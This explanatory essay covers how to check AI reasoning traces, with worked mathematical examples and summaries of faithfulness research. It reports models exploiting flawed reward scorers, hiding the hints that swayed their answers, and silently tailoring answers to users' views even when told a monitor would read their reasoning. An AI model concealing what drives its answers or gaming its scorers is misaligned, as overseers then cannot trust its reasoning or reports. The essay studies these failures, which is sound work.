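# Checking AI Reasoning Traces for Errors Without Redoing the Work

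## What a reasoning trace is and what it means to check one

A reasoning trace is the text of intermediate steps that an AI system gives on the way to an answer. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, based on all the text so far. When given a physics problem, such a model will usually write out some working before it gives a number. A student may read that working to learn the method, while a mathematician working on an open problem may read it because there is no known answer to check the result against.

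Checking a trace means finding out whether its steps hold and whether they support the answer, without solving the problem again. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) separates the query (the question and any documents that come with it), the trace and the answer. Most checking methods also need the trace divided into steps. There is no settled way to do this, so what counts as a step depends partly on who divides the trace. Many researchers split it at every blank line, but *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can break up a piece of code or a long derivation.

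### How a model produces a trace

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to train a model to reason at length. To train a version called R1-Zero, the company gave the model problems with known answers and rewarded it equally for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned model to score the output because it had seen that a model tends to exploit the flaws of such scorers during large-scale training. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew longer, its answers became more accurate, and it began to review what it had already written. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often appear at these points.

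This scheme rewarded an intermediate step only if it tended to lead to a correct final answer, which is a weaker condition than the step being true.

The raw trace is the sequence of tokens that a model generates while solving a problem. It is messy. According to *Thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops paths that fail. Anthropic's customers never see the raw trace. They can get a summary of it written by a different model, but many recent Claude models return no reasoning text by default. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI and Google also seem to show summaries.

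A write-up, by contrast, is an argument written for readers after the problem has been solved. A different model from the one that solved the problem may write it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one DeepSeek model produced the answers and another wrote explanations defending them.

One result from May 2026 came out in several of these forms. An internal model at OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) published a proof, an abridged version of the model's chain of thought (a common name for the raw trace), and a companion paper by outside mathematicians, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). According to the companion paper, the model generated the mathematics of the proof in one go, and people then improved the exposition with the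 help of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The published proof is therefore a write-up. The chain of thought contains remarks such as "Number fields deserve a closer look", which turned out to be a good hunch but which a referee could hardly mark right or wrong.

Anyone who checks a trace should know which of these texts they have. A raw trace may contain an error that the model later corrected. A summary may omit a faulty step or a sound one, so a reader who finds a gap cannot tell whether the reasoning had it too. A write-up has to give a complete argument without relying on another text, and most of what follows concerns arguments in that form. How closely any of these texts reflects what led the model to its answer is a separate question, which researchers call faithfulness.

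Even when people agree on which text to check, they disagree about what counts as an error. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, recruited physicists to mark the errors in AI solutions, and exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement in the pilot round. The researchers decided that trying an approach, finding it inadequate and moving on is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is.

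### A right answer can come from wrong steps

Take a small claim about friendship. Among n people, where n is at least 2, two have the same number of friends in the group. Friendship here is mutual: if Ana is Ben's friend, Ben is Ana's. Suppose a model returns this trace:

1. Each person has between 0 and n − 1 friends in the group.
2. That makes n possible values.
3. There are n people.
4. So, by the pigeonhole principle, two people share a value.

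The pigeonhole principle applies when there are more objects than boxes, so some box must hold at least two. Here there are n people and n values, so step 4 does not follow from steps 1 to 3, which allow everyone to have a different value.

The failure becomes visible if we replace friendship with liking, which need not be mutual, and count how many of the others each person likes. Among three people, Ana may like nobody, Ben may like only Ana, and Cem may like both. The counts are 0, 1 and 2, all different. Steps 1 to 3 are still true with "people they like" in place of "friends", but the conclusion is false, so those steps are not enough to prove it. The original claim about friends is true for every n of 2 or more, so someone who compared only the conclusion with an answer key would pass this trace.

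Real traces that reach the right answer but contain an error in the reasoning are not rare. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models in the first half of 2026. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, but 24 of those (about 16%) contained an error in the reasoning. This is a rough figure because the labels count any false claim, whether or not the conclusion depends on it, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

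Older models did far worse on harder standards. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual study by Mahdavi and colleagues, who used 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 had the right final answer, its whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the share was zero. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are little evidence about current ones. But they show that models trained and tested only on final answers can get far more answers right than full solutions.

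A model can reach the right answer even when its argument is bad. It may have memorised the item or guessed well, or two mistakes may have cancelled out. Lee and Hockenmaier also describe shortcut reasoning, where a model guesses the answer directly from the question and prints invalid steps.

The answer key can also be wrong. The physics questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of very hard problems. Of the 99 that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically meaningless reference answer.

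### Why checking can cost less than finding

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand means trying 3, 7, 11 and so on until one divides evenly, but checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) discusses a more striking case, the Miller-Rabin test for prime numbers. If a number is composite (not prime), at least three quarters of the smaller numbers are "witnesses", meaning that a quick calculation with any one of them proves the number is composite. A reader who is given a witness can confirm that the number is composite without knowing any of its factors.

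Arguments in prose have some of the same advantage. The reader can check the finished argument step by step without repeating the solver's search and its failed attempts. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians behind the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, checked the unit distance proof at OpenAI's request and reports that it did not take long to become convinced, although mathematicians had worked on the problem for nearly eighty years. But the saving depends a good deal on what the reader already knows. Litt knew the relevant number theory, while Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist writing in the same paper, says he lacks the background for a detailed assessment.

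Refuting a bad step can be cheaper still. Wang and colleagues give an example from an olympiad solution, which an AI judge caught. The solution relied on the assertion that, apart from r = 1, every root of

r^k + r^(k−1) + … + r − k = 0

has absolute value less than 1. Put k = 2. The left side becomes r² + r − 2 = (r − 1)(r + 2), which has the root −2. That is the end of the assertion, and of the part of the solution that depended on it. Nobody needs to know how to solve the olympiad problem to see this. Confirming a true step of the same kind takes more, since one value of k that works proves nothing about the rest.

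The advantage also doesn't extend to every sort of claim. Easwaran mentions routes through a network that visit each point exactly once. Someone who has found such a route can show it, but proving that none exists is generally much harder. Some proofs are also too long for anyone to check alone. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. Its proof runs to around 10,000 pages across hundreds of publications, and no one person has followed all of it.

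### Four ways to judge a step

"Is this step right?" turns out to be several questions. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the many criteria in use into four:

- *Factuality*, or groundedness: does the step agree with the information given? If the supplied document has the drummer Buddy Rich born in New York, a step that puts his birth in Chicago fails.
- *Validity*: does the step follow without error from what came before? From "Einstein was born in 1879" and "he died at 76", the conclusion "he died in 1965" fails.
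- *Coherence*: has the trace supplied what the step needs? "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if no earlier step explains where the 42 came from.
- *Utility*: does the step help to reach the right answer? If the task is to make 24 from 4, 5, 6 and 7, then 5 + 7 = 12 helps, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24.

The survey uses the term "groundedness" rather than "factuality" for the first of these, because the usual definitions of factuality cover agreement with reliable sources but not agreement with the question, such as using the exact numbers in a maths problem.

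A step can meet one criterion and fail another. In the friends trace, steps 1 to 3 agree with the question and are true. Step 4 is coherent, since it comes in its proper place and uses only material already introduced, and it fails only on validity. Utility gives the most misleading result here. Some researchers estimate it as the chance of reaching the correct final answer from a given step, which lets them score steps without human labels. Step 4 scores well by that measure because it states the true conclusion. Validity matters most to someone who wants to know whether the argument is sound, and a checker tuned to utility may not measure it.

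### How serious an error is

A checker who finds an invalid step may still not know how much damage it does. Philosophers of mathematics have developed terms for describing that damage. They coined these terms for proofs by human mathematicians, so applying them to AI traces extends their original use.

Easwaran took the word *transferable* from the computer scientist Michael Rabin. An argument is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion from the text and prior knowledge alone. It may skip steps that experts can fill in, but it may not rely on trust in the author. Suppose someone runs the Miller-Rabin primality test with ten random numbers and finds no witness, meaning a number that proves the tested number composite. If the tested number were composite, this would happen with probability at most 1/4^10, less than one in a million, so the tester has excellent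 grounds to believe that it is prime. A reader who sees only the list of ten numbers has no such grounds, because the tester might have chosen them to get this result. A reader is in much the same position when a model reports only that it tried many random cases and found no counterexample.

The term *fixable* comes from *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, 2023). An argument is fixable if other experts can correct its errors without significant new ideas. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell had in mind the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians treat as established although its proof contains many known errors.

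D'Alessandro (2023) argues in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* that mathematicians accept some flawed proofs, and adds two terms for errors. An error is *substantive* if its fix would not be routine and immediately obvious to a typical expert. It is *fatal* if it makes the argument as stated incorrect, even if the conclusion is true. An error can be one without the other: a dropped minus sign in a key equation may be fatal but take a second to correct, while a mistaken side remark may take a week to correct even though the argument does not depend on it. The errors to worry about are both substantive and fatal, and D'Alessandro calls a proof *broken* if it contains at least one.

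Step 4 of the friends trace is a fatal error, because the argument as written does not establish the claim. The trace is also fixable without new mathematics. Whether the error is substantive depends on the reader. Someone who teaches combinatorics has probably seen the problem before and will fill the gap almost without noticing. For that reader the flaw is close to a skipped line, and the trace may even count as transferable. A student who learned the pigeonhole principle last week could accept step 4 without question, or see that it fails but not know how to fix it.

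D'Alessandro concedes that the "typical expert" is an idealization, and one that is hard to define in fields with only a handful of specialists. With AI traces, the more ordinary difficulty is that the person who asked the question is often not an expert, and the same four lines may go to a professor, a student or another model.

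## Deciding whether to check the argument or the process behind it

The errors described so far are errors in an argument, where a step is false or does not follow from the steps before it. A trace can also be an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer. A checker therefore has to decide at the start whether to check the argument, to see if the steps support the conclusion, or the process, to see if the trace is faithful, meaning that those steps produced the answer.

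### Each check can pass where the other fails

Suppose a user asks a model whether 91 is prime and adds, "I'm fairly sure it isn't." The model replies that 91 = 7 × 13, so 91 is not prime. One multiplication confirms that this argument is sound. But suppose the same model calls 91 prime when asked without the remark. Then the trace is unfaithful, because it leaves out the remark that changed the answer.

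Suppose another model outputs that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91, so 91 is prime. The argument is bad because it omits 7, but it may still be an exact record of the model's process. If the model also classifies 77 and 119 as prime (both are multiples of 7) but correctly classifies 87 (3 × 29) as composite, it probably tests only for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5.

A reader who only wants to know about 91 can accept the factorisation, 7 × 13, and ignore the rest of the trace, because it would be correct even if the model had found it by luck. The same is true of a proof, as long as the reader can check all of it.

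The process matters when the text alone can't establish what the reader wants to know. The factorisation of 91 doesn't show that the model would answer correctly about 97 if the user added a wrong remark. A hospital that wants to know whether a model's advice changes with the patient's name also has to look at the process, as does a developer who wants to fix the cause of an error. The process also matters when a trace reports random tests that the reader can't see, because the report is evidence only if the tests took place.

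One might hope that faithful traces are at least more often right. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found little support for this. For each step Aᵢ in a trace, they identify a smallest set of earlier steps, σ(Aᵢ), from which the step follows given the question q. They then estimate how much the model's prediction of the step depends on that set, and how much on the rest of the earlier text:

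D₁ = Σ I(Aᵢ ; other earlier steps | q, σ(Aᵢ))

D₂ = Σ I(Aᵢ ; σ(Aᵢ) | q)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the information that Y adds about X once Z is known, and the sums include the final answer as a last step. The unfaithful share is D₁/(D₁ + D₂). It rises when, for example, step 4 needs only step 2 but the model's prediction of step 4 changes a good deal with step 3. On mathematical problems and questions that chain several facts together, unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently linked to whether the answer was correct. The measure would not detect the influence of a remark planted in the question, like the one about 91, because both sums take the question as given.

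### How often traces leave out what moved the answer

Most experiments on faithfulness add something to the question that could sway the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority, and the models followed these features without mentioning them in their chains of thought. Those models predate the long reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and its successors, so the experiment now matters mostly for its method.

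Other tests change the trace but not the question. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four from Lanham and colleagues: asking for the answer without any reasoning, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing the steps, and replacing them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake or a page of filler, it probably did not depend on the text. Lanham and colleagues found that this dependence varied a lot between tasks. Even a trace that does well on all four tests may be incomplete, because an answer can depend both on the written steps and on a hint they omit.

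Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) also used planted hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA exam collections. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a trace's length doesn't indicate that it is complete.

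Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One attributed it to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. A hint counted as influencing the model if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 runs with hints in text form. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the traces from 69.7% of these runs as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relation to model size. It was 79.4% for the hint about unauthorised access, but only 35.5% for the one about an earlier conversation.

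DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly double the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The judge matters as well, and Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods of judging to the same 10,276 traces:

| Method of judging | All traces | Traces with the professor hint | Traces from Qwen3.5-27B |
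|---|---|---|---|
| Search for telltale phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Phrase search, then a vote of three AI judges on the rest | 82.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 68.3% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by the second method and seventh by the third. The rankings differ mainly because a phrase search detects any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace treated the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A faithfulness percentage means little unless readers know how it was measured.

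The broadest of the 2026 measurements is closer to how people now use models, with access to emails, files and other tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people differ, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to infer it.

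The researchers counted how often an answer followed the preference while the trace recorded no decision to do so. On all 15 models, this happened 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the evidence came through a tool. It was also more common with raw material than with a summary in 28 of 30 comparisons. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

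Gema and colleagues then asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to detect tailored answers from the transcripts. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Luna scored 0.71 to 0.73. Showing Luna the trace along with the answer raised its score by less than 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message, and had no detectable effect when the evidence came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the trace.

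All of these experiments plant a cue, so they cannot measure how often traces are unfaithful in ordinary use. A trace that doesn't mention the cue is also hard to interpret, since the model may have learned not to report certain things. The most awkward result for someone checking correct answers is one Young cites from Cornish and Rogers. In their test on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A mention of a hint is therefore useful evidence, but the reader learns little about the process when a trace mentions none.

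### Traces that help without being about the problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked in *Beyond Semantics* whether a trace has to be about the problem at all to improve the answer. They trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace listed the operations of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell. A program could therefore replay any trace and reject it at the first illegal operation, such as exploring a wall.

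The researchers then shuffled the training traces so that each maze came with the trace for a different maze. On new mazes of the training kind, the model trained on correct traces found a valid path 79.9% of the time. The model trained on shuffled traces did so 83.3% of the time, although none of the traces it produced fitted the maze it was given. A model trained without traces found a valid path 10.0% of the time. In another pair of models, tested on an unfamiliar type of maze, the one trained on shuffled traces scored 95.4% and the one trained on correct traces scored 62.1%.

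Further training that rewarded correct paths did not fix the traces. It raised one normal model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Given these results, a model's better performance when it writes out steps does not by itself show that the steps express the reasons for its answer. The extra text may help in some other way. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it might work as an addition to the prompt that makes the problem easier for the model, even if the text makes no sense to a person.

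The results from the shuffled models don't show that the traces of ordinary language models are meaningless. The shuffled models learned from data in which someone had deliberately cut the link between trace and problem, whereas an ordinary model learns mostly from text in which people's working is relevant to their questions. When the maze model was trained on correct traces and tested on familiar mazes, 97.7% of its correct paths came with a fully valid trace. The researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary model, Qwen3 8B, and got largely similar results, but they warn that its unknown earlier training confounds the comparison. Their position is that such text need not have a meaning people can interpret, which leaves open that it sometimes does.

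None of this weakens a check of the argument. The program that replays a maze trace gives the right verdict whether or not the trace had anything to do with the path. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend having a third party verify the solution where safety matters, and not relying on the trace as a view of the model's internal computation.

### What developers let a reviewer see

Checking the process usually requires the raw trace, which outsiders cannot get for the leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the company's API does not return the reasoning text, although developers can pass the reasoning back in encrypted form to continue a conversation. Anthropic also returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form, and says it provides only a summary in order to prevent misuse. Several recent Claude models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning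 in the answer when asked.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an outsider could not repeat their experiment on the raw traces of a current Claude. Raw traces remain available from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host the model can return the raw text, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now. The limited access to raw traces elsewhere is probably why the 2026 measurements by Young and by Gema and colleagues cover only open-weight models.

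A reviewer who has only a summary cannot insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or tell whether a hint missing from the summary was also missing from the raw trace. In Young's rough keyword count across the 12 models, about 87.5% of the raw traces mentioned the hint that had changed the answer, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A summary may well keep more than a final answer does, but a reader who has only the summary cannot measure how much more.

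Someone checking the argument loses far less, because they can ask for a complete write-up and check that. It doesn't matter if the model wrote it afterwards.

### Checking the computation behind a step

People with full access to a model can also examine its internal computation directly. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which uses the process as evidence about the argument. It predicts whether a reasoning step is correct by examining the computation that produced it. The researchers applied CRV to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, in four stages.

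1. They replace the parts that are hard to interpret. Each layer of the model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, whose internal numbers have no obvious individual meaning. For each block the researchers train a *transcoder*, a substitute that imitates what the block does but has only a few active features at a time. Some of these features match a recognisable idea, such as multiplication.
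2. They build a graph for each reasoning step. Starting from the model's output, they trace backwards to find which features and which words of the input contributed most. The result is a network of these parts, with a weight on each connection for the strength of its influence.
3. They prune the graph to its most influential parts and turn it into a fixed list of numbers. These include how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they connect.
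4. They train a classifier on these numbers, using steps already labelled correct or incorrect.

A simple program labelled the steps for arithmetic and true-or-false logic expressions. For GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, a larger Llama model labelled the steps and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of the labels by hand. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong steps. The methods used for comparison rely on the model's output probabilities or its internal activations.

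| Steps tested | Best rival | CRV trained on the same task | CRV trained on one other task | CRV trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 (logic), 0.55 (GSM8K) | 0.91 |
| Logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 (arithmetic), 0.46 (GSM8K) | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 (arithmetic), 0.44 (logic) | 0.71 |

CRV beats rival methods on every task it has trained on, so the computation does contain evidence of errors. But what a classifier learns from one task transfers poorly to others. A classifier trained on logic does slightly worse than guessing on word problems, and one trained on arithmetic does worse on them than the best rival method. Training on all three tasks recovers most of the loss, but this requires labelled errors from each kind of problem, which a checker facing a new kind will not have.

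Even on familiar tasks, when CRV is set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also flags 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative, a checker that reads the step. In arithmetic, the program that supplied the labels already checks steps perfectly with almost no computation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that CRV takes too much computation to be a practical verifier.

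CRV's advantage is that it can point to a cause. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly worked out 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the other 7. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers used the graph to find one unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Two hand-picked repairs cannot show how often this would work, but they are better evidence of what caused an error than anything the model writes about itself.

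## Testing the result before reading the steps

Anyone can test a model's answer, even without being able to examine its internal computation. The quickest tests take less than a minute and need only the last line of the trace. It makes sense to run them first, because if the answer is wrong, the reader knows before reading any steps that the trace has an error somewhere.

### Quick tests of an answer

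The easiest test is to substitute the answer back into the question. Suppose a model solves √(x + 6) = x by squaring both sides, and returns x = 3 and x = −2. Substituting 3 gives 3 = 3, but substituting −2 gives 2 = −2, so the second answer is wrong. This only tests the answers the model gave. A model that divides both sides of x² = 5x by x will return x = 5, which passes, but miss x = 0.

If the answer is a formula, the reader can try small cases. A model might claim that a polygon with n sides has n(n − 3) diagonals. A triangle has none, which agrees with the formula. But a square has 2 and the formula gives 4, because it counts each diagonal twice. Sometimes even five cases are too few. When straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle, and no three lines cross at the same point inside it, they divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5. The formula 2^(n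 − 1) matches all five counts, but for n = 6 it gives 32 and the correct count is 31.

In physics, the reader can also check units and magnitudes. A pendulum of length L takes about 2π√(L/g) to swing there and back, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that turns the fraction upside down gets an answer in "per second", which can't be a time. The upside-down formula also fails in the extreme case, because it makes a very long pendulum swing very fast. If the model drops the 2π, the units are still right, but a one-metre pendulum would take 0.32 seconds, which is far too fast. If it writes π for 2π, the result is 1 second instead of the correct 2 seconds, and many readers would accept it.

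A claim about all cases is false if it fails in one, so a reader can also search for a counterexample, usually with a short program. Running code on test inputs is one such search. The search may stop too early to find one. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but equals 41 × 41 when n = 40.

It is also hard to say how strongly a failed search for a counterexample supports a claim. Easwaran discusses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians believe it, partly because nobody has found a counterexample among the first several million numbers. But there is no agreed probability that such a search would find one if the conjecture were false. In the Miller-Rabin primality test, by contrast, each random trial has at least a 3/4 chance of detecting that a composite number is not prime.

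### Confirming a certificate

Sometimes an answer comes with a certificate, an object that lets others confirm the answer with much less work than finding it. The factorisation 8,051 = 83 × 97 is a certificate that 8,051 is composite. A much less obvious certificate appeared in July 2026 and refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to take one point with n complex coordinates to another. The Jacobian determinant of a map is an expression built from its partial derivatives. Where it is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then no two points anywhere go to the same place, and another polynomial map undoes the first.

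Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X, as Monash Lens recounts in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes the map out in full. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

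F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Confirming the counterexample takes two computations:

1. Differentiate each of the three formulas by each of the three variables, and combine the nine results into the determinant. Every term with a variable in it cancels, which leaves −2.
2. Put in the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). All three go to (−1/4, 0, 0). Two of them would have been enough.

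The second computation is short enough to do by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two coordinates come to 0 in the same way. The determinant is more tedious to compute by hand, but a computer algebra program can do it, and the blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes Mathematica code for this.

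This is quick because both computations are routine algebra on existing formulas. Finding the formulas was harder. Tao explains that the map has degree seven, so its determinant could have had degree 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, a slip that affects nothing else.) Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such a map.

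A reader who has done the two computations doesn't need Fable's trace, because the conjecture would be false in three dimensions even if the trace were full of mistakes. For anyone who would rather not do the algebra, Ramos and colleagues confirmed the map with the proof checker Isabelle, and checks in Lean, another system, appeared on the day of the announcement.

The certificate doesn't explain why such a map exists. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that account for which terms appear in the formulas, but not for their coefficients. Tao's post gives a more geometric account. A typical cubic polynomial of the kind Tao uses is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear factor and a quadratic one. The map comes from multiplying these two factors back together, which is why three points land in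 the same place. But Tao had no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step, and verified it by calculation.

### A true conclusion passes every test

The claim in the earlier trace about friendship was that in any group of two or more people, two have the same number of friends. The last step misused the pigeonhole principle, but none of the tests above would reveal the error.

With two people, either both have one friend or both have none. With three people, there are 8 possible patterns of friendship, and in each of them at least two people have the same number of friends. A program could check all 32,768 patterns for six people and find no counterexample. It would find none for any other group size either, because every group of two or more people includes two with the same number of friends. These checks would give the reader good reason to believe the conclusion, but they would not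 show whether the argument for it is valid.

Replacing friendship with liking exposed the flaw, but that tested the inference, not the conclusion. Testing the conclusion can refute an argument if the conclusion is false, but it can't show that the argument is correct.

The certificate for a claim about groups of every size would have to be a proof, perhaps one that a program can check line by line. A single example, like the Jacobian map, can't establish such a claim.

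### Checking a long calculation with random vectors

Some results are too large to test by hand but have a structure that makes random tests very effective. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two matrices (square tables of numbers) without multiplying them again. Suppose a model claims that AB = C, where

- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4),
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8),
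- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51).

The last entry should be 50. To check the claim, pick a vector r at random, with each entry 0 or 1. Work out Br, multiply the result by A, and compare it with Cr. If the claimed product is right, the two always agree. Here there are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error exposed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error exposed |
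| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |

A round of this test misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices and however few entries are wrong. To see why, let D = AB − C. If the product is wrong, D has some non-zero entry d, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then

d·rⱼ + s,

where s depends only on the other entries of r. Fix those other entries, so that s is a fixed number. If rⱼ = 0 the total is s, and if rⱼ = 1 it is s + d. These differ, so at most one of them is zero. Since rⱼ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the error stays hidden at most half the time. After 20 rounds with independent vectors, the chance of missing it every time is at most 1/2²⁰ = 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million.

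The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries. A round of Freivalds' test takes at most 3n², because it multiplies a matrix by a vector only three times. For n = 10,000, 20 rounds take at most 6 billion multiplications, while redoing the work by the schoolbook method takes a trillion. Faster multiplication methods exist, so the real saving is smaller. For the 2 × 2 example, the check takes more work than the multiplication.

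The reader has to choose r at random, and the model must not have access to it before answering. If the reader always used (1, 0), the check would miss any errors the model put in the second column.

A reader can also use random values to check other algebra, including the Jacobian determinant. If the determinant were not −2 everywhere, adding 2 to it would give a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 18. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, such a polynomial is zero at no more than a fraction 18/N of the points whose coordinates come from a set of N numbers. So a reader who picks three random whole numbers between 1 and 1.8 million as coordinates and computes the determinant there has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing a false claim.

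### Spot checks, and proofs that spread their errors

A reader short of time might try random checks on the steps of a trace. Say the trace has 40 steps, one of them is bad, and the reader examines 10 chosen at random. Even if the reader recognises a bad step on sight, the 10 will leave it out with probability 30/40, or 75%. If 10 of the 40 steps are bad, the chance of missing them all is

(30/40) × (29/39) × … × (21/31) ≈ 3.5%.

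Spot checks are good at exposing a trace with errors throughout, but they often miss a single mistake in an otherwise careful argument, and one mistake may invalidate the conclusion. To have only a 5% chance of missing a single bad step, the reader would have to check 38 of the 40 steps.

Freivalds' test does better because one wrong entry in the matrix affects the outcome for at least half of the possible vectors. A bad step in a written argument has no such effect on the rest of the text, and the sentences around it can all be true.

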